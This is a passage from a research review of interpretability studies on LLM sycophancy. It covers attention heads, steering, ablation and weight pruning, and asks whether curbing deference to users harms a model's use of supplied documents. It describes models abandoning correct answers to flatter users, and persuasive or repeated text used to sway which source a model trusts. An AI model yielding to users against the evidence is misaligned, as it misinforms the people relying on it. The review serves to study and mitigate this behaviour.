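An opinion head's output is probably closer to a pointer than to an answer. It seems to mark which answer the user prefers, and a later head has to look that answer up in the same prompt. To test this, the researchers moved a head's output from one trivia question to an unrelated one and checked whether the first question's wrong answer became more likely. Moving an answer retrieval head's output had a substantial effect, but moving an opinion head's output had only about a fifth of that effect.

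| Model | Answer retrieval begins | Sycophantic answers left after patching opinion heads | Largest gain from ablating one head | Largest loss on plain questions from ablating one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 17 | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | Layer 18 | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 28 | 23.0% (10 heads), 13.1% (20 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

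The patching figures start from 100% because the opinion had changed the answer to every selected question. Four heads account for most of the effect in Llama, while in Mistral and Gemma it is spread over more heads. The fourth column shows gains in accuracy on prompts with a wrong opinion, where accuracy started at zero. The researchers also ablated the heads cumulatively and report that in Llama, ablating a small set removed most of the sycophantic agreement with minimal loss of accuracy on plain questions.

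The ablation results are more relevant to a developer than the patching results. Patching replaces only the part of a head's output that differs between the two prompts, but it needs a copy of the prompt without the opinion. A developer who had that copy could just use the model's answer to it. Ablation needs no such copy, but it removes everything the head does. As the researchers note, a head that carries the opinion may have other functions. Reading documents could be one of them.

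### Stated opinions and bare challenges

Chen and colleagues repeated the head-by-head patching with other kinds of prompt, because a head that responded only to the phrase "the answer is (B)" would be of little practical use. They compared the ten most influential early heads each time. In Llama, eight of the ten were the same as before with free-form trivia questions, which have no option letters. Eight were also the same when the user disagreed in a second turn and proposed another answer.

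In the most impressive variation, the user describes the answer without naming it, for instance calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". Again, eight of the ten heads were the same, and the effects of the early heads correlated closely with those in the original format (r = 0.86), so the heads can't simply be copying a word from the user's message.

They play a much smaller part when the user only asks "Are you sure?" In that case just four of the ten heads were the same, and the correlation fell to 0.27. Several of the heads specific to this challenge carry the model's original, correct answer and seem to suppress it. That makes sense, since the user has offered no alternative for the model to adopt. Removing the opinion heads would therefore probably leave much of this second kind of yielding in place. (Four of ten is still far more than chance.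 Llama has 544 heads before layer 17, so two random sets of ten would share 0.2 heads on average.)

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B respond when a user doubts an answer without giving a reason. They trained a classifier on each attention head's activations to distinguish replies that gave up a correct answer from replies that kept it. The most informative heads were in the middle layers. While the model wrote its second answer, these heads attended mostly to the user's doubt and the model's own apology, whereas the least informative heads spread their attention over the whole conversation.

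Steering the informative heads away from giving in to the user reduced the share of right answers abandoned from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama. Not all of the Llama reduction can be attributed to the targeted direction, because steering its heads in a random direction also reduced the share, to 42.7%. On two other question sets, MMLU and ARC, the targeted steering reduced the share by 1 to 8 points.

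Steering doesn't seem to have simply stopped the models from changing their answers. The published accuracy figures imply that Llama corrected a wrong first answer on about 12% of all questions before steering and 11% after it, while Gemma's corrections rose from about 11% to 18%. This is much better than in Lee's experiment with Qwen3-4B, where steering nearly eliminated corrections. But the user's challenge contained no evidence, and Genadi and colleagues tested no documents, so their results don't show whether the steered models would still change an answer to match a supplied passage.

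### Agreeing with true and false claims

Separability would be more useful if a developer could reduce a model's agreement with false claims without making it reject true ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for this distinction in a model's activations, using questions the model could answer correctly. They computed one direction for *sycophantic agreement*, where the model repeats a false claim, and another for *genuine agreement*, where it repeats a true one.

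In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). They began to diverge around layer 10, and by layer 25 the similarity was about 0.07. The direction for praise had little similarity to either at any layer. The early layers thus seem to represent that the model is agreeing, and only later layers represent whether the claim is true.

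Averaged over layers, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points and the more affected of the other two behaviours by only 1.0. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 7.1 and 0.6 points. But the unsteered models almost never agreed with false claims on these easy questions, so the researchers had to steer towards sycophancy to see an effect. The results show that a model can become more sycophantic while still accepting true claims, but they don't guarantee that steering away from sycophancy would be as selective.

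The distinction between sycophantic and genuine agreement may also be wrong for documents. Every answer was already in the model's memory, so every true claim matched that memory. A passage that gives 1881 contradicts it, just as the visitor's 1902 does. Updating to match the passage could therefore look more like sycophantic agreement than genuine agreement, and steering against sycophancy might suppress that updating.

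*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* adds to this concern. The study compares two tasks in twelve open-weight models. In one, the user proposes a right or wrong answer and asks "Am I correct?" In the other, the model judges whether an isolated statement is true. The study ranks the heads for each task by how much their output differs between true and false versions. Depending on the model, between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same for both tasks. These shared heads appear to signal that a claim is false even when the model goes on to agree with it.

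In Gemma-2-2B, silencing the shared heads raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. In Qwen3-8B, silencing the equivalent heads lowered sycophancy by 61 points. Accuracy stayed at 50%, which is chance level for true-or-false statements. A developer who silenced such heads without testing the particular model could easily make it more sycophantic.

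The signal seems to survive training against sycophancy. Preference training cut Mistral-7B's sycophancy from 28% to 2%, yet a classifier trained on the model's activations during sycophancy still recognised false statements about as well as before. The training probably changed what the model does with the signal. This makes amplifying the signal in the archive's assistant risky, because it might also fire when a passage contradicts the model's memory. Opinion heads look like a safer target, since they carry the user's answer and little information about the correct one.

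The findings of Genadi and colleagues partly conflict with the overlap between sycophancy and judging truth. When they steered Gemma-3 in a direction associated with truthfulness, its accuracy improved but it gave in about as often as before. The truthfulness and sycophancy directions also shared only about a third of their top heads. The type of pressure may explain part of the disagreement, since one study used stated answers and the other bare challenges. The same head can also write in different directions for different tasks, so two behaviours may share heads and still respond to different steering.

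How separate the directions are also depends on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in to a user on factual questions with adopting the user's opinion on questions with no correct answer. The steering directions for the two behaviors were nearly unrelated in Llama-3.1-8B (cosine similarity −0.11) but closely aligned in Gemma-3-12B (0.84). A developer can't assume that directions that are separate in one model will be separate in another.

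Even perfectly distinguishable directions may not correspond to separate mechanisms. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, instructed a Gemma-2 model to be agreeable out of warmth, for approval or to avoid conflict. A classifier could distinguish the three kinds of agreeableness from the model's activations with 100% accuracy, although they used mostly the same attention heads. Adding one of the directions to a neutral run reproduced up to 98% of the corresponding change in behaviour. Removing the directions from an agreeable run changed the output by less than 7%, so the model evidently had other ways to produce the same behaviour.

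### What else the opinion heads might carry

The evidence that ablating opinion heads is safe comes from questions without any context. A model that ignored everything in its prompt except the question could still do well on them. Chen and colleagues used the version of their trivia questions that leaves out the accompanying passages. Their result shows that the model can still recall 1874 from memory without its opinion heads, but leaves open whether it can still read 1881 in a supplied document.

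The researchers' method of identifying the heads leaves the same gap. The plain and opinion prompts differ by one sentence, in which the user gives a wrong answer. Comparing them would pick out heads that carry users' opinions, but also heads that carry any answer asserted in the prompt. To distinguish the two, the researchers would have needed to test prompts in which a textbook, a stranger or a passage supplied the answer, and they did not.

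Their experiment on a base model comes closest to testing this view. Since a base model has no established notion of a user, they replaced the user's opinion with the bare statement "The answer is (B)." They also gave this statement to the chat version of the same Llama model. Seven of the ten most influential early attention heads were the same in both models. The base model was given the statement without a speaker, so most of these heads can evidently carry an asserted answer without a user to defer to. This fits better with the view that sycophancy is a form of in-context updating than with the view that a user's opinion has its own route.

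Later training did strengthen these heads. The ten strongest early heads in the chat model had an average effect of 0.116 on the normalized scale, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The answer retrieval heads had almost identical effects in the two models (0.118 and 0.117). Chat training teaches models to follow instructions and use supplied material, and either could have strengthened heads that pick up answers from the prompt, so the increase is not clear evidence that chat training teaches deference to users.

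The description experiment also counts against the view that the heads respond only to the user's opinion. If they can identify an answer from a description that shares no words with it, they may well be able to identify one from a sentence in a passage.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that text other than a user's opinion can take a similar path. The researchers placed a short persuasive passage for a wrong answer before the options of a factual question. Heads in earlier layers read key words in the passage, such as the name of the wrong answer, and altered the model's representation of the options. A few later heads then attended to the wrong option and copied it. In Llama-3, the most important of these "decision heads" is in layer 17, the layer where Chen and colleagues found that answer retrieval begins in Llama-3.1. The routes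 for opinions and passages therefore probably join at this stage, and an intervention on the later heads would likely affect both. Sun and colleagues did not compare their earlier heads with opinion heads, so the routes may still be separate before that.

They also trained a small correction to the way the decision heads direct their attention. On factual questions, it raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points across four models and preserved at least 95% of their decisions when there was no persuasion. In a second task, the models chose the best of four retrieved web documents, one of which contained an added instruction to prefer it. A correction trained for this task made the models choose the manipulated document 29 to 47 points less often. But when no document had been manipulated, it preserved only 68% to 82% of their original choices. Many of those choices may have been close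 enough that any small change would alter them, and the task tested how models choose a source, not how they read one. Still, the side effects were much larger in the document task, and a test using only questions without documents would have missed them.

Two studies show that models represent something about who is speaking, but neither shows that any attention heads process a user's words but not a third party's. *When Truth Is Overridden*, which found more sycophancy towards first-person opinions than third-person ones, also reports that the difference between "I believe" and "they believe" is visible deep in the models' activations, while a user's claimed level of expertise is not. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, attributed wrong answers to medical questions to people of varying expertise. Models adopted the wrong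 answer more often when the person had more authority, and information about the correct answer faded at a late layer in proportion to that authority.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would ablate the opinion heads while a passage states the answer. The researchers would first identify the heads with pressure-only prompts, as Chen and colleagues did, and then switch them off in all three of the lighthouse conditions. The two views predict different answers:

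| Prompt | If the heads carry only users' opinions | If the heads carry any asserted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor says 1902 | 1874 | 1874 |
| Passage says 1881 | 1881 | 1874 |
| Passage says 1881, visitor says 1902 | 1881 | 1874 |

Good evidence exists so far only for the first row, where both views predict the same answer. The passage-only prompt is the cleanest test because it contains no user opinion that could conflict with the document. If the updating rate fell as far as the yielding rate, selectivity would not improve. A question about the number of steps in the tower would show whether the model had also become worse at plain reading.

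A mixed result is quite likely. The updating rate might fall by less than the yielding rate, because a passage contains more text than an opinion and may reach the answer through additional heads. Including a one-line claim credited to a history of the coast would therefore help. If the ablation blocked that claim but not the passage, the heads would seem to carry short assertions of an answer from any source. The ablation might then be acceptable for an archive that supplies full passages, but it would not be for a system that passes on bare answers from a lookup tool.

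The test would also need a control in which the researchers ablate as many other early heads, since removing any heads may do some damage. The results of pinpoint tuning and of random steering in Llama-3.2 show how much of an apparent success can come from untargeted interventions.

A companion experiment could use patching to find the early heads that most affect whether the model gives the passage's answer. Researchers would patch activations from a prompt without the passage into the same prompt with it, then compare the top ten heads with the opinion heads. If eight heads were in both groups, that would suggest the model processes the passage much like a stated opinion, while almost no overlap would be strong evidence for a separate route.

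None of this would require much computing power. Chen and colleagues ran each of their analyses on a single graphics card in no more than four hours. The trivia dataset they used comes in a version with passages, so a team could add the passages back and edit the answers in them.

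## The view that deferring less to users strengthens the use of documents

However a model processes a user's opinion, that opinion can compete with a document to determine the answer. Suppose the archive's passage gives 1881 but the visitor insists on 1902. If the assistant answers 1902, it is both being sycophantic and misreporting its document. On the third view, these are the same mistake, so a model that defers less to users should use documents better.

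This is the most welcome of the three views for a developer, and part of it is true by definition. In CoPE-Bench, He and colleagues count every item on which the model follows the user over a passage as a failure to use the passage. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, go further and include the use of evidence in their definition of sycophancy. They pair each question with two texts that support opposite positions. A model counts as sycophantic if its answer changes when a user claims authority and the text stays the same, or if its answer stays the same when the researchers swap one text for the other. Most people would call an assistant stubborn if it always answered 1874 regardless of the visitor and the passage, but this definition counts it as sycophantic.

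A definition can't tell a developer whether curing one failure also cures the other. When a prompt contains both a passage and a user's wrong claim, almost every answer is the document's (X), the user's (W) or the model's own from memory (A), so

share of X = 100% − share of W − share of A

Suppose the archive's assistant gives the passage's year on 50% of such items, the visitor's year on 40% and the year it remembers on 10%. A change to the model then cuts the visitor's share to 10%. The assistant will follow the passage 80% of the time if those 30 percentage points go to the passage, but still only 50% of the time if they go to memory. The third view holds only if most of the points go to the passage.

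### Climate claims that a user disputes

Koneru and colleagues provide the best evidence that deferring to users weakens models' grounding in documents. Their 770 claims come from the fourth and fifth U.S. National Climate Assessments, and the model had to say whether the experts' confidence in each was very high, high, medium or low. The model first saw only the claim. The researchers then added, one at a time, a description of the evidence, the main uncertainties and research gaps, and the experts' account of their confidence.

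They crossed these four levels of evidence with four kinds of prompt. In the neutral kind, the user only asks for the confidence level. In the other three, the user states a contrary belief, doubts the rating, or reports that other researchers disagree with it, always arguing for the rating furthest from the correct one. That is "low" for claims that the experts rated high or very high, and "very high" for the rest. The researchers ran all 16 combinations on each of the 19 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and took the answer each model gave the highest probability.

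The table gives accuracy when the user cites other researchers. Each column adds to the evidence in the one before.

| Model | Claim only | + evidence | + research gaps | + experts' account of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

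Qwen2.5-7B showed much the same pattern as Mistral-7B. It scored 50.5% on the claim alone when nobody objected, so the appeal to authority eliminated nearly all of its correct answers, and the evidence restored many of them.

These recoveries are less impressive than they look. The experts rated 53.9% of the claims "high", so a model that always answered "high" would get that score, and Mistral's best result under pressure is less than five points higher. The last step also nearly reveals the answer, because the experts' account describes their confidence in the same standard terms as the rating. Even there, Qwen2.5-32B reached only 66.5%, and Koneru and colleagues report that models still shifted towards the user's rating. This result best supports the third view, because models sometimes followed the user even when the document more or less stated the answer.

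The measured effect is probably larger than an opinion alone would produce, because the published prompts for all three kinds of objection end by asking the model to "rate it accordingly". A model that answers "low" may be obeying that request as much as deferring to the user's belief, and training against sycophancy might not change how it treats requests.

The kind of objection also matters. When Llama-3.1-8B saw only the claim, an appeal to authority lowered its score slightly, from 31.8% to 28.3%, but the score fell to 14.7% when the user called the rating too high and asked whether the model was sure. Making a model more resistant to one kind of objection might not make it more resistant to the other.

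Larger models did not reliably resist pressure better either. When the prompt contained only the claim and an appeal to authority, Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-0.5B got every claim wrong, while the smaller Gemma-3-270M scored 54.2%, the same as without pressure. Answering "high" every time would give almost the same score, so the pressure probably had no effect because this model's answers depended little on anything in the prompt, which would make it a poor choice for the archive.

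### When partial evidence made yielding worse

In the Llama and Gemma rows of the table, the user's influence grew as the researchers added evidence, until the last step. Gemma-3-12B lost ten points when they added the description of the evidence, and another five when they added the research gaps. If documents and users simply competed for influence, more evidence should have reduced the user's influence.

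Its errors also became more serious. To measure this, Koneru and colleagues used the *ranked probability score*, which penalises an answer more the further it lies from the correct rating:

RPS = (P₁ − O₁)² + (P₂ − O₂)² + (P₃ − O₃)²

The ratings run from very high to low. P₁ is the probability the model gives to the first rating, P₂ to the first two together, and P₃ to the first three. Each O is 1 if the correct rating is among those covered by the matching P, and 0 if not. For a claim rated "very high", a model certain of "high" scores 1 and a model certain of "low" scores 3. Gemma-3-12B's score rose at both steps, so its answers moved further from the experts' rating as well as being wrong more often.

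The researchers suggest that a statement of uncertainty, by itself, gives the model room to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour. More charitably, a model that moved towards "low" may have been combining the user's objection with genuine support in the text, since research gaps are real reasons for lower confidence and the user was arguing for "low" on 76% of the claims. In neutral prompts, though, added background usually improved accuracy, so the gaps alone didn't mislead most models. The charitable explanation also does little to account for the earlier drop, when the added text described the evidence *for* the claim.

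The same problem could arise at the archive if its passage gave 1881 with a note that the early harbour records are incomplete. The note doesn't support 1902, but a deferential assistant might treat it as a reason to agree with the visitor. Making the assistant less deferential could help a good deal here, provided it still reported the uncertainty.

### How much weight users and documents carry

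Koneru and colleagues varied the user's objection but kept the document fixed, so their results don't show whether the user or the document influences a model more when both make the same kind of claim. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested this directly in 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They used multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics, each in 13 versions. One version contained no assertion. Four contained a single right or wrong assertion, from either a user or a document. The other eight contained one assertion from the user and one from the document, in every combination of right and wrong and in both orders.

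The "document" was a single sentence. In the plainest form, the user's version reads "The answer is bank, I assume" and the document's reads "The answer is bank, documents say". The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each source changes the odds of a right answer, allowing for whether the model knew the answer anyway. Their main measure is

user-to-document ratio = (factor by which a correct user assertion multiplies the odds of a right answer) / (the same factor for a correct document assertion)

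For GPT-4o mini on the common-sense questions, a correct assertion from the user multiplied the odds by about 12 and one from a document by about 18, a user-to-document ratio of 0.66. Across all models and both sets of questions, the ratio averaged 0.895, and the document carried more weight in 39 of 54 cases. However, the ratio ranged from 0.43 to 1.55, so a developer can't assume that a particular model favours documents. Shapira and colleagues found the same general tendency in frontier models, which sided more often with a credible source than with the user.

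The ratio uses only correct assertions, so it doesn't measure how well models resist wrong ones. Models kept a correct answer about 41% of the time when a user contradicted it and about 31% of the time when a document did. Documents were therefore also more persuasive than users when they were wrong. This greater deference to documents is useful if an archive's passages are more up to date than the model.

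Post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant, increased the weight of documents relative to users. The average ratio of the user's influence to the document's fell from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama models and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3. This fall alone is not enough to support the third view, because the ratio can fall while both sources lose influence. On the mathematics questions, post-training cut the user's effect on the odds in Llama 3 8B from a factor of about 60 to 12, and the document's from about 50 to 18, so the ratio fell from 1.20 to 0.65. On the common-sense questions, the ratio also fell in the same model, but the document's factor rose from about 8 to 11.

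### When a model cannot tell the sources apart

The preference for documents almost disappeared when the assertions sounded natural. For a second set of prompts, GPT-4o rewrote each claim as a full sentence about the question. For example, both the user and the document stated that a revolving door serves as a security measure at a bank, and the sentence ended with either "from what I recall" or "according to recent findings". The average ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.97 on the common-sense questions and from 0.84 to 0.99 on the mathematics questions.

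An intervention that discounts users but not documents requires the model to keep track of which source each claim came from. The words that identify the speaker make up much of "The answer is 1902, I assume", but in "The Carrow Point lighthouse first guided ships into the bay in 1902, from what I recall", they are a short phrase added to a claim that could have come from a local history. If the model gives this second sentence nearly the same weight as a similar one in a document, training it to distrust the user's sentence may well make it distrust the document's too.

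The averages may hide models that lean in opposite directions. The test also gave the models unusually few clues for telling the sources apart, because both assertions were single sentences in the same message. A real assistant can receive its passages in a marked block, with titles and several paragraphs of text, which should make this easier.

A source's position mattered more than its label. On the common-sense questions, whichever source was closest to the question had more influence. When the user's assertion was closest, its median share of the total influence was 29.1%, against 21.7% for the document. When the document was closest, its share was 35.8%, against 19.9% for the user's assertion. The remainder came from the model's own knowledge.

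Position may help explain why an earlier study found the opposite preference. In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 2, two passages that differed mainly in the answer they supported. One passage was part of the user's query and the other was presented as retrieved text. Wrong information misled the models more often when it came from the user, up to about three times as often. In the researchers' illustration of the set-up, the user's text comes immediately before the question and the retrieved text comes after the question. The study also used older models, and the users supplied whole passages instead of one-line claims.

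Li, Guo and colleagues distinguish this "authority bias" from sycophancy because the user supplies information without expressing a preference. If a visitor to the archive pastes in a newspaper cutting that gives 1902, the cutting is some evidence, so a model trained to resist unsupported opinions might still prefer it to the archive's own passage. Reducing sycophancy wouldn't fix that failure of grounding.

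### Rankings among sources, and how repetition reverses them

Models do seem to rank sources when the labels are clear. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's date of birth. The people, places and organisations were fictional, so the models could not answer from memory. The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources. Government agencies carried the most weight, followed by newspapers, and then private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

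By analogy, a model should rank an archive's catalogue above a visitor. The analogy is loose, because none of the sources was the model's user. Repetition can also reverse the models' ranking of sources. When Schuster and colleagues showed a social media account's table twice and a government agency's table once, all the models switched to the social media answer, and the probabilities moved by about 30 percentage points on average. When they credited a single copy of the table to two different accounts, the shift was only about 6 points. The models responded far more to repeated text than to the number of sources.

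A visitor who names 1902 in four messages in a row also repeats a claim without adding evidence. The experiment repeated whole tables rather than a user's remarks, so the effect on conversations could be smaller, but repetition could plausibly help a persistent user overcome a model's preference for documents.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect, though usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to match the original model's answers, using the loss

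loss = 0.2 × D(original without repetition, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, copy with repetition)

where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the copy's answer probabilities are from the original's. The second term teaches the copy to answer as though it had seen each table only once, while the first discourages it from changing its ordinary preferences. Together with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% in comparisons between a government source and no source. The preference for the government source shrank too, from 29.6 to 21.5 points.

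This is encouraging for efforts to remove a bad influence and keep a good one. But Schuster and colleagues included a term in the loss specifically to protect the good influence, and it still fell by more than a quarter in that comparison. Training against sycophancy would lack this protection if it included no documents.

### From competing sources to an actual intervention

These studies measure how models weigh competing sources. None tests whether making a model less sycophantic towards users alone changes how it uses documents, so the benefit expected under the third view is an inference. Koneru and colleagues state that they tested no mitigation.

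This view has some support, because users and documents that disagree largely cancel out each other's influence. In the experiments of Li, Chu and colleagues, a wrong document alone shifted the models' answer probabilities on the common-sense questions by an average of 5.65 bits, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. When a user asserted the right answer alongside the same document, the shift was only 2.05 bits. A model that disregarded the user should therefore have stayed much closer to the document. However, in these disagreements one of the two sources always gave the correct answer, which was often also the model's answer from memory. No item had three competing answers, so the experiment can't show whether a model that ignored a wrong user would follow the document or its memory when those two conflicted.

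Li, Chu and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on a mix of questions that came with no assertion, a correct one, a wrong one or conflicting ones. Of these studies, theirs came closest to testing an intervention against deference in general.

| Model | Keeps a right answer when a source is wrong | Adopts a right answer when its own was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 18% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 67% | 65% |
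| Llama 3 8B, before | 25% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B, after | 59% | 65% |

If every right answer that a model gives up counts as yielding, Qwen's selectivity rose from 10 to 32 points and Llama's from 11 to 24. Both models also became more resistant to changing their answers. The researchers describe acceptance of corrections as still high, but a drop from 92% to 65% is serious for an assistant whose job is to use what it receives. The figures also combine users and documents, so they don't show whether the models became equally resistant to both.

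The test's scoring is also a problem for the archive. Li, Chu and colleagues judged answers by whether they were true, so a model lost marks for following a document that was wrong. But to use updated information, a model has to follow documents that contradict its memory. Training a model to do well on this test could therefore teach it to reject a revised passage in favor of its memory.

Mohsin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against the view that training a model to resist pressure also makes it more faithful to documents. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with separate rewards for resisting pressure and for staying faithful to the supplied text, along with some smaller terms, and its faithfulness score rose from 0.091 to 0.182. When they left out the faithfulness reward, the model still resisted pressure well, but its faithfulness score was only 0.093. The test is not ideal, because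 this model's answers had shifted very little under pressure before training, so there was little deference to remove.

Even if the third view is right about disputes, it covers only one form of faithfulness, following the document when the user contradicts it. When a visitor asks about the lighthouse without suggesting a year, the model has no user opinion to resist, so reducing deference has no obvious way to improve its use of the passage. It could easily make that use worse if the model becomes less likely to replace the date it remembers, 1874, with the one in the passage.

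The net effect on faithfulness would depend on how often visitors express an opinion. Suppose the passage contradicts the model's memory on 100 questions, and in ten of them the visitor also asserts a wrong year. An intervention that raises the assistant's use of the passage by 30 percentage points in those ten cases, but lowers it by only five points in the other 90, would gain three faithful answers and lose four or five.

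## Whether the same internal parts serve both behaviours

The five-point loss in that example is invented. Whether a real intervention would cause one depends partly on whether yielding to users and updating from documents rely on the same parts of the model.

Two teams have looked for shared parts. Shapira and colleagues removed weights that support sycophancy and tested whether this also impaired updating. Ma and colleagues listed the components that contribute most to each behaviour and compared the lists.

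### Choosing a thousand weights

For each of two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Shapira and colleagues collected 512 conversations in which the model gave in to a user on a multiple-choice question it could answer correctly on its own. In half of them the user endorsed a wrong option, and in the other half the user only doubted the right one.

They then estimated how much less likely these sycophantic replies would become without each weight. The *loss* of a reply, ℓ, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so a higher loss means a less likely reply. The gradient ∂ℓ/∂w measures how fast the loss rises as the weight w increases. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −w, so

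change in loss ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

If a weight is 0.02 and its gradient is −3, the estimated change is +0.06, which means the reply becomes about 6% less probable. The weight's *pruning score* is the average of this estimate over the 512 conversations.

A weight with a high pruning score may also be useful for other tasks, such as recalling facts. The researchers therefore built a *preservation set* of another 512 examples, half of them general instructions and half factual questions with no opinion attached. A weight's *preservation score* is the average absolute value of the same estimated change on these examples. In each weight matrix, they protected the 0.005% of weights with the highest preservation scores. They ranked the remaining weights by pruning score within their matrix, pooled the rankings, and set the top 1,000 weights to zero all at once.

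The estimate is calculated for one weight at a time, so it can miss weights that matter only in combination. The choice of weights may therefore be less than ideal, but this doesn't distort the results, which come from running the pruned model.

Neither set of examples contained a claim from an expert, textbook or tool. The researchers therefore did not select for damage to updating, so any later damage is informative. For the same reason, the procedure did nothing to protect weights used for updating.

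As a control, the researchers instead zeroed 1,000 randomly chosen weights, matched to the targeted weights in size and in number per matrix.

### What pruning removed and what it left

On new questions with the same wording as the pruning set, Llama gave up 57.4% of its right answers under user pressure before pruning and 37.5% after it. Random pruning left the rate at 57.4%. Llama also improved under forms of pressure that had not been used to select what to prune. Its rate fell from 84.7% to 48.6% when the user pushed back after an answer, and from 89.7% to 55.4% when the user argued for the wrong option. Qwen's rate on the original wording fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. Both pruned models were still quite sycophantic, so pruning was more useful for studying the mechanism than for eliminating sycophancy.

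General ability changed little, with no score on twelve benchmarks falling by more than four points in either model. On BoolQ, one of the twelve, Llama went from 85.0% to 84.4%. BoolQ's yes-or-no questions normally come with a Wikipedia passage, but Shapira and colleagues label the task as reading comprehension without stating whether their prompts included the passages. If they did, the passages were ordinary ones that mostly agree with what a model learned in training, so the score would not show whether the model follows a passage that contradicts what it learned.

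A task with made-up labels gives better evidence that the pruned models could still use their prompts. The researchers showed a model eight reviews labelled with two meaningless words, such as "foo" and "bar", one for positive reviews and the other for negative, then asked it to label a ninth. Because they reassigned the words each time, the model had to work out their meaning from the examples. Llama scored 90% before pruning and 88% after. On a similar task with four news topics, it scored 42% before and 43% after. With only 100 questions per task, small losses could go unnoticed, but pruning did not stop the model from picking up new information.

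The intervention also left Llama's general tendency to please largely unchanged. The share of its feedback on users' work that was overly positive was 49.4% before and 49.9% after. Its score on the open-ended questions in ELEPHANT, a test of social sycophancy, was 93.7% before and 92.7% after. The role of the 1,000 weights therefore seems to concern claims about answers.

### The same claim from a user and from a source

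The researchers next gave the pruned models claims attributed to reliable sources, such as "A standard authoritative textbook states that the answer is" followed by an option. After pruning, the models changed their answers less often in response to these claims too, including when the claim was right and the model's first answer was wrong.

To measure smaller shifts, the researchers used log-odds. If p is the probability of an answer, its log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)). They measured how far a claim naming an answer raised that answer's log-odds, and how far a doubt lowered the log-odds of the doubted answer. The table gives these shifts before and after pruning, with the percentage fall in brackets.

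| Claim | Llama, user | Llama, reliable source | Qwen, user | Qwen, reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right answer (model was wrong) | 5.91 → 2.95 (50%) | 6.14 → 2.86 (53%) | 19.06 → 13.29 (30%) | 24.86 → 18.72 (25%) |
| Names a wrong answer (model was right) | 5.59 → 3.63 (35%) | 6.49 → 3.88 (40%) | 16.37 → 9.42 (42%) | 24.97 → 15.91 (36%) |
| Doubts a wrong answer | 1.59 → 1.32 (17%) | 1.84 → 1.57 (15%) | 11.71 → 7.63 (35%) | 17.20 → 11.29 (34%) |
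| Doubts a right answer | 3.33 → 2.97 (11%) | 4.24 → 3.68 (13%) | 14.05 → 8.53 (39%) | 22.61 → 13.43 (41%) |

If Llama gave the visitor's 1902 a probability of 1% before the visitor spoke, a movement of 5.59 would raise it to about 73%, while a movement of 3.63 would raise it only to about 28%.

Pruning reduced Llama's movement towards a user's wrong answer by 35% and its movement towards a source's right answer by 53%. On those figures, it damaged useful updating more than it reduced sycophancy. Pruning appeared to do the opposite in Qwen, where the reductions were 42% and 25% respectively.

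Neither comparison is fair, because the figures come from different questions. A user can mislead a model only on questions it first got right, while a source can correct it only on questions it first got wrong. Models may well change their wrong answers more readily, and pruning could affect the two kinds of question differently, regardless of whether a user or a source challenges the answer.

Each row of the table avoids this problem because the user and the source make the same type of claim about the same questions. Within each row, the percentage drop in the user's influence is within about six points of the drop in the source's. In Llama the source usually lost slightly more of its influence, and in Qwen the user usually did. Pruning therefore acted much like a general reduction in the influence of any claim about the answer.

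This is bad for selectivity because reliable sources started with more influence than users in every row, so a similar percentage cut tends to reduce their influence more in absolute terms. The source's lead over the user shrank in seven of the eight comparisons and stayed the same in the other. When a claim named the right answer, Llama responded slightly more to the source than to the user before pruning, and slightly more to the user afterwards.

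In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of claims that named an answer by 35% to 53%, but reduced the effect of doubts by only 11% to 17%. Llama's pruned weights therefore seem to matter mainly for adopting an answer that someone has supplied. In Qwen, doubts lost about as much of their effect as named answers did.

Each of these sources contributes a single sentence, so the experiment shows only that following users and following credited claims rely on some of the same weights. An assistant that has to find 1881 among other dates in a passage may also rely on weights that pruning did not remove.

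### How many of the weights are the same

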